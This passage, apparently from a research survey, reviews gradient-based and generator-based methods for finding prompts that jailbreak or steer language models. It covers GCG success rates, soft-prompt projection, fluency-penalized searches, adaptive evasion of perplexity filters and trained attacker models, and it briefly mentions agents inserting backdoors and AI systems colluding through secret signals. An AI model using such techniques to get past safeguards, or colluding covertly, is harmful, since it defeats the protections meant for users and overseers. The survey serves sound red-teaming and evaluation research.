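Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found a similar decline within the Gemma 3 family. Success fell from 100% at 270 million parameters to 58% at 1 billion, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They used a relative of GCG that optimizes a probability for every token and gradually sharpens these probabilities into a choice of token. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, including the smallest model's incoherent replies. Phrase matching can greatly overstate success. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by phrase matching but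 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. The zero at 12 billion is harder to dismiss, but Cakar and colleagues had little compute, so a longer search might have got further.

Older results don't show the same trend. At least in the Llama-2 family, size alone did not protect models from GCG. Arditi and colleagues list its success rates on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, as 34.5% at 7 billion parameters, 28% at 13 billion and 36% at 70 billion.

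A search can also succeed in making a model comply but fail to get a harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a universal GCG suffix got an average harmfulness score of 0.28 out of 1 on unseen requests to Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the scores were below 0.05 even on the requests used to fit it. The Qwen models did comply, but wrote about topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this failure by restating the request in the target. It also fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' account, since a suffix that crowds out the request can remove the topic along with the reason to refuse. The low scores therefore show that GCG's optimization didn't produce harmful answers, not that these models resist it.

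Token search can succeed more often with a better target and a better optimizer. The *Claudini* experiments included GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target was an empty reasoning section followed by the verdict "safe". On 40 harmful requests, the best existing token search succeeded 47.5% of the time, and one designed by an AI agent reached 80%. A one-word verdict is easier to force than a long harmful answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 4%. Still, a target that skips the reasoning probably helps, because a reasoning model that is forced only into an agreeable opening may still reason its way to a refusal.

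The same agents also developed search algorithms on three 7-billion-parameter models, using only random targets. When the researchers ran these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside data, the best ones forced it to output the word "Hacked" in all 50 test cases. The best existing method, after tuning, reached 82%. Search algorithms developed on 7B models can therefore work on a model ten times the size. Success rates carry over much less well, because they depend on the target, the budget and the judge as well as the model. Rando and Vaiter's success rates of 52% to 90% are therefore weak evidence of how well random search would work on a current large model, a question they leave to future work.

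GCG needs gradients, so outside evaluators can't run it directly on closed models. They can only optimize a suffix on open models and test whether it transfers to closed ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues got success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, but only 2.1% on Claude. Liu and colleagues cite a later study of 13 open models that found that such transfer was poor and inconsistent.

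## Why do solutions found as vectors often fail as text?

Greedy coordinate gradient tries only real tokens, but each step takes hundreds of forward passes. Optimizing free vectors usually takes less compute, so an evaluator might search with vectors and convert the result to text at the end. The standard conversion method, nearest-token projection, replaces the vector at each position with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. The resulting text rarely has the same effect as the vectors, a loss called the projection gap. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attacks failed after projection. When Akar projected soft suffixes that had made small models answer in German, the resulting strings produced no German answers.

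### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, the vocabulary had three tokens, and the input had one open position. Let the loss at the point (x, y) be

L(x, y) = 10(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²,

and suppose the model shows the target behavior whenever the loss is below 5.

| Input | Position | Distance from the optimized vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized vector | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
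| "cup" | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| "red" | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 11 |
| "sky" | (1, 3) | 2 | 4 |

A search that starts at "red" can follow the gradient to (1, 1), where the loss is zero. Projecting that point to the nearest token gives "cup" and raises the loss to 10, almost where it started. "Sky" would have worked, although it is the farthest of the three tokens from (1, 1). Projection fails here because distance counts both coordinates equally, but the model is far more sensitive to the first.

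Of the 10 points lost, four are unavoidable, because no token scores higher than "sky". The other six come from choosing "cup" instead of "sky", and a better conversion could recover them. On a real model, an evaluator can't work out this split without knowing the best string.

### Making the vector more tolerant

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single vector that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer. When they projected the vector to the nearest token, the loss returned to about its level before training. To find out why, they trained two such vectors from different random starts and measured the loss at points on the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so a vector could change slightly and still work. When they projected the points to tokens, the loss was high along the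 whole line. They concluded that the nearest token was usually too far from the vector to keep the loss low.

They then tried to raise the tolerance by adding random noise to the vector during training. Training still converged when the noise was ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but projection still ruined the result. One likely reason is that random noise spreads over thousands of directions and barely affects any one of them, while projection can wipe out the few directions that matter. In the toy example, "cup" differs from the optimized vector only in the sensitive coordinate. Other distance measures didn't help. Projecting every 300 steps and then resuming the search also failed, because the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink.

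### Projecting in the forward pass

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that keeps a continuous copy of the prompt but runs the model only on real tokens.

1. Project each vector to its nearest token.
2. Run the model on these tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous vectors, not to the tokens.
4. Repeat, and project once more at the end.

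In the toy example, suppose the continuous copy is at (1, 1) and the step size is 0.05. The nearest token is "cup", where the gradient is (−20, 0), so the copy moves to (2, 1). "Cup" is still the nearest token, so the same gradient moves the copy to (3, 1), which is closer to "sky". A method that reset the vector to "cup" after each step would never reach "sky", because each step would end at (1, 1) and project back to "cup". Wen and colleagues describe this stagnation in earlier methods. They took the remedy, keeping a continuous copy, from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values, where small updates also have to add up before a weight changes. The remedy isn't guaranteed to work, and it works here partly because "sky" lies in a helpful direction.

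Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find eight-token prompts that describe a picture. They optimized the prompts on a model that matches images to text, then passed them to an image generator with the same text encoder. On one dataset, the similarity between the original and generated pictures was 0.697 with PEZ and 0.408 with eight free vectors. Restricting the search to tokens helped here because the free vectors did not transfer well to the second model.

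PEZ has been less useful against chat models. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier gradient-descent methods, including PEZ, had negligible success against refusals. PEZ also failed in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026), which optimized embeddings that make an image generator produce nearly the same picture every time. Projection, PEZ and greedy coordinate gradient all lost most of this effect, which the paper attributes to the effective regions being extremely narrow. Yet some ordinary prompts have the same effect because the model learned it for them in training, so text that works can exist without being near the optimized vectors.

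### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Another approach gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. In the toy example, the best mixture is about 68% "sky" and 32% "red", with a loss of 2.1. Keeping only the token with the largest weight gives "sky". The optimizer cannot reach (1, 1), because no mixture of the three tokens produces that point.

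Real vocabularies offer less protection because they have many more tokens than their embeddings have coordinates, so mixtures of tokens can reach a large region between individual tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prompt Waywardness* that searching over word probabilities is therefore much like searching over embeddings. The methods below also push each mixture towards a single token.

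*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which adds random noise to the tokens' scores before converting them to weights. A temperature setting controls how concentrated the weights are, and at temperatures near zero almost all the weight falls on one token. After the search, Guo and colleagues draw strings from the learned probabilities. Some of these fail even when the search has succeeded, so they keep drawing until one works or they reach a limit. The method did very well on older text classifiers, cutting one model's accuracy at sorting news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%.

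Geisler and colleagues replaced the noise with projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, they move the weights to the nearest valid set of weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. For example, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the weights are still too spread out, a second projection concentrates them further. The algorithm then takes the heaviest token at each position, runs the model on that string, and keeps the best string so far, so every success it reports was achieved with real tokens.

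On Vicuna-7B, with 60 seconds per prompt, this method got past refusals 87% of the time, compared with 83% for greedy coordinate gradient and 40% for GBDA. These 2024 figures come from phrase matching, which tends to overstate success. In one run, the search narrowed about 65,000 candidate tokens per position to about ten, but it still sometimes took many steps to find a better string. Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective token prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures. The second projection may not matter much, since it lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01.

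### Raising the price of a mixture

An optimizer can also start with free use of mixtures and pay more for them as the search goes on. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used this to test process reward models, which score the individual steps of a written solution. They took flawed solutions to competition math problems and searched for extra tokens that would raise the score. From the score they subtracted λ times the entropy of the weights,

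−Σ p log p,

summed over all tokens and positions. A position that has settled on one token has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two tokens has 0.69. They raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. An even split therefore cost almost nothing at first but about 0.07 by the end, which is a lot when the score cannot exceed 1.

On the smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.289 with one added token, to 0.576 with 50 and to 0.954 with 100. The 100 tokens also worked beyond the eight training solutions, raising the score of eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. A single free vector raised this model's score substantially, although a single token barely did.

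The same search raised Skywork-7B's average score on the training solutions only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to counting only the worst step when they scored solutions with the Qwen model. They suspect that tokens that raised one step's score lowered another's. But when they trained a language model to write solutions that the Qwen model would score highly, the language model soon reached a perfect score by writing one introductory sentence and no mathematics. Unlike the token search, it did not have to keep the flawed solution.

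### The same target with tokens and with vectors

Few studies search for both tokens and vectors on the same task. Akar's activation-matching experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the tokens and vectors had the same target. The table shows the share of 30 English prompts that each model answered in German when given twenty added tokens or twenty free vectors.

| Model | Steering strength | Tokens | Vectors |
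|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

Vectors did better than tokens in every comparison except the one in which Qwen gave many empty replies. The optimizers also differed, running 250 steps for tokens and 150 for vectors, so not all of the differences come from the search space. When Akar repeated the token search on Gemma at strength 1 with higher numerical precision, the rate rose from 53.3% to 70%, which Akar considers within the variation between random seeds.

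The token space probably wasn't the main obstacle either, since "Please answer in German" takes far fewer than twenty tokens and would probably work on most of these prompts. But the objective rewards a prompt for matching activations, not for making a clear request. At strength 2, starting the token search from that sentence left Gemma's rate unchanged and lowered Qwen's to 90%.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on another harmless task. They used editing techniques to overwrite facts in a model's weights, then trained one prefix to restore the original answers. On facts not used in training, a prefix of 16 free vectors restored 80.07% of the model's original predictions, and a token prefix restored 49.0%. This comparison is less controlled because the objective for the vectors had two extra terms, including one that rewarded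 copying the unedited model's predictions.

Token search can fail as text too, because the tokenizer may split the text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. For instance, the tokens "un" and "happy" spell "unhappy", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. To avoid this, Baser and colleagues also allowed only token sequences that stay the same when converted to text and back. Without this check, a search can return a sequence that nobody can produce by typing.

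### What a vector solution shows about text

An evaluator has to search over text to learn whether any text works, because neither a success with vectors nor a failed projection can show this. All of Akar's projected strings failed, yet token search with the same length and objective found strings that worked on 53% to 97% of prompts.

The nearest tokens also don't reliably explain what the vectors do. Khashabi and colleagues tested this by training soft prompts for five classification tasks on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They added a penalty that pulled each soft prompt towards a text they had chosen, such as instructions for an unrelated task. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens had at least 94% word overlap with the chosen text, and the soft prompts lost no more than 2% of their accuracy. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, while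 its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts pulled towards a correct description of their task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, and the model's layers can turn small differences within that region into very different behavior. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, likewise found that changes too small to alter any nearest token still changed how chat models behaved. Khashabi and colleagues' experiment shows that a soft prompt's nearest tokens can spell out text unrelated to what the prompt does, so an evaluator can't tell from the tokens alone whether they describe its effect. It doesn't prove that nearest tokens are always wrong, because these soft prompts were trained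 to be misleading.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) lists three ways to judge whether a text is faithful to a soft prompt: whether it lies close to the vectors, leads to similar outputs, or does about as well on the task. The misleading prompts pass the first test, so the other two are more informative. Some newer methods do not use nearest tokens. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had the model generate descriptions of a soft prompt from its internal activations, and the descriptions became more faithful as the soft prompt got better at its task. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. Used as prompts, the translations kept 32% of the original performance on average.

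Even when a text translation works well, the vectors may have contributed little to its success. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a text prompt derived from a soft prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on an object-detection benchmark, as good as the best dedicated prompt search, but the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2.

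## What changes when the input must read as natural language?

Token search usually returns gibberish, so an evaluator who wants prompts a person might write has to build that requirement into the search. The search then needs a measure of fluency that a program can compute for thousands of candidates.

### Measuring fluency

Most methods measure how natural text is by its perplexity or the natural logarithm of perplexity, cross-entropy. A perplexity of 40 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 40 equally likely options. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40, for 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The paper treats text with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as reasonably ordinary.

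Both measures reward predictability, which isn't the same as fluency. If a text repeats one word 20 times, the model might give that word a probability of 0.0001 the first time, 0.01 the second time and 0.9 each time after that. The text's perplexity would be about 2.2, far lower than that of a normal sentence. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity was an unreliable guide to the fluency of model outputs, both for this reason and because complex but well-written text can score badly. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency more closely. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) found that a model's imitation of human writing had a lower perplexity under GPT-2 (9.0) than the human writing itself (23.7).

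Perplexity becomes a worse measure of naturalness when a search optimizes against it. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT* (Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming), found prompts that looked like nonsense to people but had low perplexity under the model being attacked, including one that scored 17.6. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compute perplexity without a neural network, using how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. This measure is harder to exploit in obscure ways, but it ignores everything beyond neighboring tokens.

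Cross-entropy can still work well as a rough measure of naturalness. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) had five people rate 80 sentences from four methods, and the ranking from these ratings closely matched the ranking by cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). However, the sentences ranged from incoherent to perfectly natural, which made them easier to rank than sentences of similar quality.

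### A penalty on improbable text

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced, adds a fluency penalty to GCG. It maximizes

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t),

where t is the prompt, f(t) is the score to be raised, such as the activation of one neuron, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy. The weight λ sets the price of gibberish. With λ = 0 and a single prompt, EPO is the same as GCG. The right weight depends on the scale of f and on how readable the prompt needs to be, so EPO searches with several weights at once.

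1. Start with eight random prompts and give each of eight weights, from 0.1 to 10, one place in the population.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist tokens, as GCG does, and create 32 variants with one token changed.
3. Pool the 256 variants. For each weight, keep the variant with the highest L_λ.
4. Repeat for 300 steps. Every 30 steps, keep only one prompt and rebuild the population from it, which helps the search leave dead ends.

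For one of their harmless targets, Thompson and colleagues tried to make Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, continue the prompt with "dog". They banned the word from the prompt because otherwise the search often repeated it. The score f was the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of "dog" minus that of the highest-scoring other token. A gap of d makes "dog" eᵈ times as likely as that token. They list seven prompts for this target, and the table shows which has the highest L_λ at each of three weights.

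| λ | Gap f | "Dog" compared with its strongest rival | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.6 times as likely | 91 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" |
| 1 | 3.24 | 26 times as likely | 208 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" |
| 0.1 | 4.57 | 97 times as likely | 6,718 | "canine not running", then fragments of code |

Going from the first prompt to the second raises f by 2.27 and cross-entropy by 0.82, so f rises by about 2.8 per unit of cross-entropy. Going from the second to the third raises f by only about 0.4 per unit. With a weight of 1, the second prompt therefore scores higher than the first or the third. Varying the weight traces a curve, called a Pareto frontier, of prompts that no other prompt beats on both strength and fluency. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in searches for prompts that reproduce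 another prompt's effect.

Each run only approximates this curve, sometimes poorly. In 60 runs on the same neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. This is partly because the search swaps one token at a time. If a useful word consists of two tokens, the search has to add them one after the other, and the half-finished word makes the prompt less fluent without raising the score.

### Letting a language model propose the words

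A search can mostly avoid proposing improbable tokens instead of penalizing them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, which writes a suffix from left to right using the target model's predictions.

1. After the user's request, draw k different next tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. This gives k candidates.
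2. Extend each candidate with k more tokens drawn in the same way, giving k² candidates.
3. Compute the loss of each and keep the k best.
4. Repeat until the suffix has 40 tokens, then return the best one found.

BEAST needs no gradient, and its objective has no fluency term. The number k controls both speed and readability. With k = 3, each step compares nine candidates, all made of fairly likely tokens. With k = 15, it compares 225, so the search can select stranger ones. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST got past refusals 66% of the time in ten seconds with k = 3, and 98% of the time in under three minutes with k = 15. These rates come from phrase matching, but human raters agreed with it in 96% of the 50 cases they checked for k = 15. On Llama-2-7B, BEAST reached only 12% in two minutes.

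BEAST draws its tokens from the model, but that doesn't guarantee a fluent result. When Sadasivan and colleagues rejected every prompt whose perplexity exceeded the highest among the original requests, success on Vicuna-7B with a two-minute budget fell from 96% to 70%. BEAST also can't change an early word later. Even so, it finds some inputs that token search misses. *ADAPT* searched for text that activates internal features of Gemma-2-2B, and BEAST beat GCG on 43.6% of 486 features. GCG did better in the model's first layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last.

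### Several losses at once

Thompson and Sklar combined both ideas because fluent searches had done badly on well-defended models such as Llama-2. Their method takes its candidate tokens from a language model's predictions, and it can insert, delete or swap them anywhere in the prompt. It minimizes the sum of four losses:

- A forcing loss makes the first few tokens of the reply agree to the request.
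- A distillation loss covers the rest of the reply. Thompson and Sklar first fine-tune a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the original model's predictions, or its internal activations, match the copy's. This addresses a common failure, where the model starts to agree and then refuses after all.
- A fluency loss averages the prompt's cross-entropy over several models, since a nonsense string is unlikely to fool all of them.
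- A repetition loss adds (c − 1)^1.5 for every token that occurs c times, divided by the prompt's length. A token that occurs twice adds 1 before the division, and one that occurs ten times adds 27. It also punishes ordinary uses of "the".

Thompson and Sklar report the best-known result, a 96% success rate on Llama-2-7B with an average perplexity of 33, compared with 56% and over 100,000 for GCG. But for this test they left out the repetition loss and measured fluency with only one model, and they note that the prompts often repeat tokens, so the low perplexity is weak evidence that the prompts read naturally.

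They used all four losses to fit one prompt to ten requests and three models. It worked on 88% to 90% of new requests to those models, at perplexities of 106 to 124, but on only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B. The text before the request is a long, dreamy ramble, and the text after it is a less readable jumble of formatting instructions. On Llama-2, the prompt depended more on the instructions, since removing them cut success from 90% to 1%, while removing the ramble cut it to 43%.

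The result also depends on where the search starts. Long searches that began with random tokens produced patches of English, French and Japanese, each fairly fluent on its own. Changing one token at a time can't easily merge these patches, because a patch becomes less fluent partway through the switch to another language. Searches that started from an empty prompt or from human writing avoided this mixture.

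### Features and stories

ContextBench (ICLR 2026) tests how well such methods combine strength with fluency. It has two tasks without backdoors and a third in which the search must find a secret trigger. Graham and colleagues accept any text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetition. The upper limit corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, which is so generous that even the "dog" prompt that ends in fragments of code would pass.

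The feature task is to write text that activates a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder as strongly as possible. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as French text or a semicolon. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of features and beat GCG on 92.4%. These rates cover only the 102 of the benchmark's 205 features that belong to Gemma-2-2B, and count only those for which both methods produced text in the accepted range. GPT-4o produced such text for 75 features, but more than half of its texts fell outside the range, probably because they were too predictable.

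EPO's advantage over GPT-4o doesn't depend on this filter. With all texts included, EPO's texts reached on average 3.3 times the highest activation seen in examples from training text, while GPT-4o's texts reached 0.7 times. GPT-4o had received those examples and an automatic description of each feature, but the descriptions were sometimes misleading. EPO used the gradient instead and found, for example, that one feature responds mainly to the number "1".

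EPO's advantage over GCG is less certain, because Graham and colleagues let EPO keep eight prompts at a time and GCG only one. *ADAPT* gave each method six prompts and set no fluency limit, and GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features. When Graham and colleagues optimized a feature's average activation over the text instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, even within the accepted fluency range.

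In the story task, the method rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a target word a more likely continuation than the natural one. The task has 100 stories with five target words each, but the main results use one word per story. GPT-4o alone beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and beat EPO-Assist, a version in which GPT-4o periodically rewrites EPO's candidates, on 83.3%. GPT-4o's instructions contained the target word when it worked alone, but not when it assisted EPO. Both EPO and EPO-Assist received the word only through the score. This was probably less of a disadvantage than it sounds, because a gradient can reveal the word. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO wrote the target word into the sentence eight times.

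A search can satisfy its objective in an unintended way. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan that experts find either "sound" or "rash". To make "rash" more likely, a writer would make the plan seem hasty. EPO instead produced a nonsensical sentence mentioning shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. The objective measured only the word's probability, and both meanings share one token. A fluency penalty can't prevent this, because a grammatical sentence about shingles would have the same effect. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the general point that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

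### Does it matter whether the input is natural?

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, and more informative about why the model behaves as it does. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) address a related problem in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*. An AI agent might behave well in one situation but insert a backdoor into code in another, and they ask how to find the second situation. They want to find "bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks", which they admit are hard to define. One commenter on the post objects that enough optimization over inputs can make any model produce almost anything, so the existence of a bad input proves little. In reply, someone suggests asking instead whether the model would misbehave "of its own accord" on inputs that nobody designed to cause it. Another reader proposes limiting the search to plausible inputs,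 as judged by perplexity.

Attackers don't need to write naturally, which is an argument against requiring fluent prompts. Boreiko and colleagues point out that human red-teaming has missed many unnatural but very successful attacks. A fluency constraint would make an automated search miss them too. Developers can block high-perplexity prompts, but attackers can adapt to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on ten models from 2023 and 2024 with a filter that accepts 99.9% of natural text. A random search that starts from a hand-written template had an average success rate of 89% without the filter and 82% when adapted to it. GCG's rate fell from 28% to 24%. BEAST and PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the request) were designed to produce readable prompts but reached only 10% and 13%.

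These results show that a lenient perplexity filter offers little protection, and that a test restricted to fluent prompts would have greatly understated the risk. They don't show that readable prompts are just as effective, because text can pass this filter without being anything like normal English. The filter's limit is a perplexity of 38,276, which is higher than the 32,000 that would result from guessing uniformly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens.

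In red-teaming against deliberate misuse, the search should allow any string an attacker could send, because requiring more fluency than the deployed system does would hide failures. If the system has a perplexity filter, the search should include that filter at its real threshold.

The argument for natural inputs applies to a different goal, finding out what a model might do in ordinary use. Even then, fluency is a poor measure of how likely an input is. A 36-token text with a perplexity of 40 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸, so no user will ever type it by chance. Its effect on the model matters for ordinary use only if many similar texts have the same effect, which an evaluator can test by rewording it. A strict limit on perplexity can also exclude realistic inputs. Thompson and colleagues found a neuron that responds to "for example" and also responds strongly to "exmaple", a typo people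 do make. Some failures that worry Irving and colleagues, such as two AI systems colluding through a secret signal, need not involve natural-looking text at all.

Finding natural text that strongly activates a model may not require an optimizer. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile as ways to find text that pushed the model's activations in randomly chosen directions. EPO found much stronger examples when there was no fluency limit, but the scan did slightly better when cross-entropy had to stay below 6.

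The claim that fluent inputs are more informative has mixed support. In *ADAPT*, adding a fluency penalty to GCG weakened activations, and three raters, one of them a study author, found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret. Prompts with higher activation were easier to interpret, even without a penalty. This suggests that anyone trying to understand a feature should look for strong activation first and add a fluency penalty only if the prompts are unreadable.

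In capability elicitation, an evaluator can read a natural-language prompt and check it for answer forcing. Fluency doesn't prevent answer forcing, since a clear English sentence can state the answer outright.

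## What do prompt-writing models find that token search does not?

Even a fluent token search builds its prompt one token at a time. An evaluator can instead have a second language model write whole prompts. This prompt generator, p_θ(x | y), takes a target behavior y and returns a prompt x. The evaluator searches for a better generator by training its weights θ or changing its instructions. In practice, the search covers only prompts the generator is reasonably likely to write, although the formal search space is unchanged because a language model gives every token string some probability.

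### How to train an investigator

Li and colleagues call their prompt generators investigators and train them in three stages. One of their harmless targets is the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic".

1. **Fit a reverse model.** Getting a reply from a prompt is easy, but working back from a reply to a prompt is hard. Li and colleagues therefore ran the target model on up to a million prompts, recorded the replies, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict each prompt from its reply. The resulting model writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to elicit the exact words.
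2. **Improve it by preference optimization.** For each target y, the generator writes several prompts. Li and colleagues score each by log p_m(y | x), where p_m is the target model, and pair a better prompt x_w with a worse one x_l. They then train the generator to maximize

   log σ(β log[p_θ(x_w | y) / p_ref(x_w | y)] − β log[p_θ(x_l | y) / p_ref(x_l | y)]).

   Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, p_ref is the generator before the update, and a larger β keeps the new generator closer to p_ref. This needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.
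3. **Penalize what earlier rounds found.** After the second stage, the generator often just tells the target model to repeat the phrase. The next round starts again from the reverse model, with the reward

   log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y),

   where p_prev is the average of the generators from earlier rounds.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose "Repeat after me" plus the phrase scores −0.1 and an unfinished quotation scores −1, so the first round favors repetition. If that round's generator writes the repetition prompt half the time and the quotation once in a million tries, then with λ = 0.5 the new rewards are about 0.2 for repetition and 5.9 for the quotation, and the second round moves to quotations. Li and colleagues found a real prompt of this kind, "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which leads naturally into the target phrase.

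The third stage is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which builds its solution by averaging partial solutions, one from each round. The final generator writes each prompt by picking one round's generator at random and using it.

For behaviors defined by a rubric, Li and colleagues had one model write a reply that would satisfy the rubric, then had an investigator look for a prompt that elicits this reply. When they skipped the first step and trained the investigator directly on the judge's score, it did no better than the reverse model.

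### What the investigators found

Li and colleagues tested five tasks, mostly on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. The investigator models had to elicit ordinary web text, exact harmful strings, answers to harmful requests, common misconceptions, and replies that show symptoms listed in a psychiatric manual. They usually wrote 25 prompts for each target, and only the best one counted.

On web text, preference optimization raised the average log-probability of the target from −1.23 to −0.92, but it cut the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its prompts are, from 0.90 to 0.40. The mixture of four rounds had a higher entropy of 1.43 and a lower average log-probability of −1.15. However, its best prompt per target scored −0.53, compared with −0.62 for preference optimization alone, so the mixture is the better choice for an evaluator who only needs one prompt to work.

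On 50 harmful requests, variety added nothing to the success rate:

| Investigator | Attack success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | 42% | 0.33 |
| Preference optimization (round 1) | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.55 |
| Mixture of rounds | 98% | 2.08 |

The strategies included casting the model as a villain, forbidding caveats and asking for a single example of bad advice. A person could have thought of any of these and can read them and see roughly why they work, which is rarely true of a GCG suffix.

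Li and colleagues report that their investigators elicited 98.8% of the harmful strings and answers to all 50 requests, compared with 57% and 56% for GCG. They note that the comparison is not direct, because the GCG figures come from Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 with different test items. The harmful-string task also lends itself to answer forcing. In each of the four rounds, the example prompt that Li and colleagues print contains the target string and an order to reply with it. Entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.70 over these rounds, so it can rise a good deal while the strategy stays the same. The later prompts are also less fluent, with misspellings and the same word repeated several times in a row.

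The misconceptions better show what this search adds, because the rubric accepts any wording. To elicit the belief that red angers bulls, an investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The model replied that the cape's color and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Nobody would take that question for an attack, and a student might well ask it. In a less convincing success, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten by a vampire, the model played along, and this counted as a false belief about vampires.

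The full method elicited 85.2% of the misconceptions, but the reverse model alone elicited 81.7%. Most of the success therefore came from 25 tries by a model that had only learned which prompts tend to precede which replies. Pooling three rounds raised the rate to 93% but took 75 tries per target.

The clearest evidence that habits matter comes from changing the reverse model's training data. Li and colleagues normally used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include human-written jailbreaks. When they switched to UltraChat, which is synthetic, the investigator models still succeeded on every request to Llama-3.1-8B. But the same prompts' success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% with WildChat to zero with UltraChat.

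### Rewriting without training

An evaluator can also change only the generator's input and leave its weights alone. In PAIR (2023), an attacker model is given the request, its earlier prompts, the target's replies and a judge's scores, and then writes a new prompt. TAP, from the same year, has the attacker write several revisions at each step, discards those that drift off topic, and continues from the highest-scoring ones. Both methods work with black-box access and start afresh for every request, while an investigator does most of its learning in advance. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) timed other attackers and found that prompted ones took 2.6 to 3.6 seconds to generate an attack, while trained ones running locally took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds.

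### Why trained generators repeat themselves

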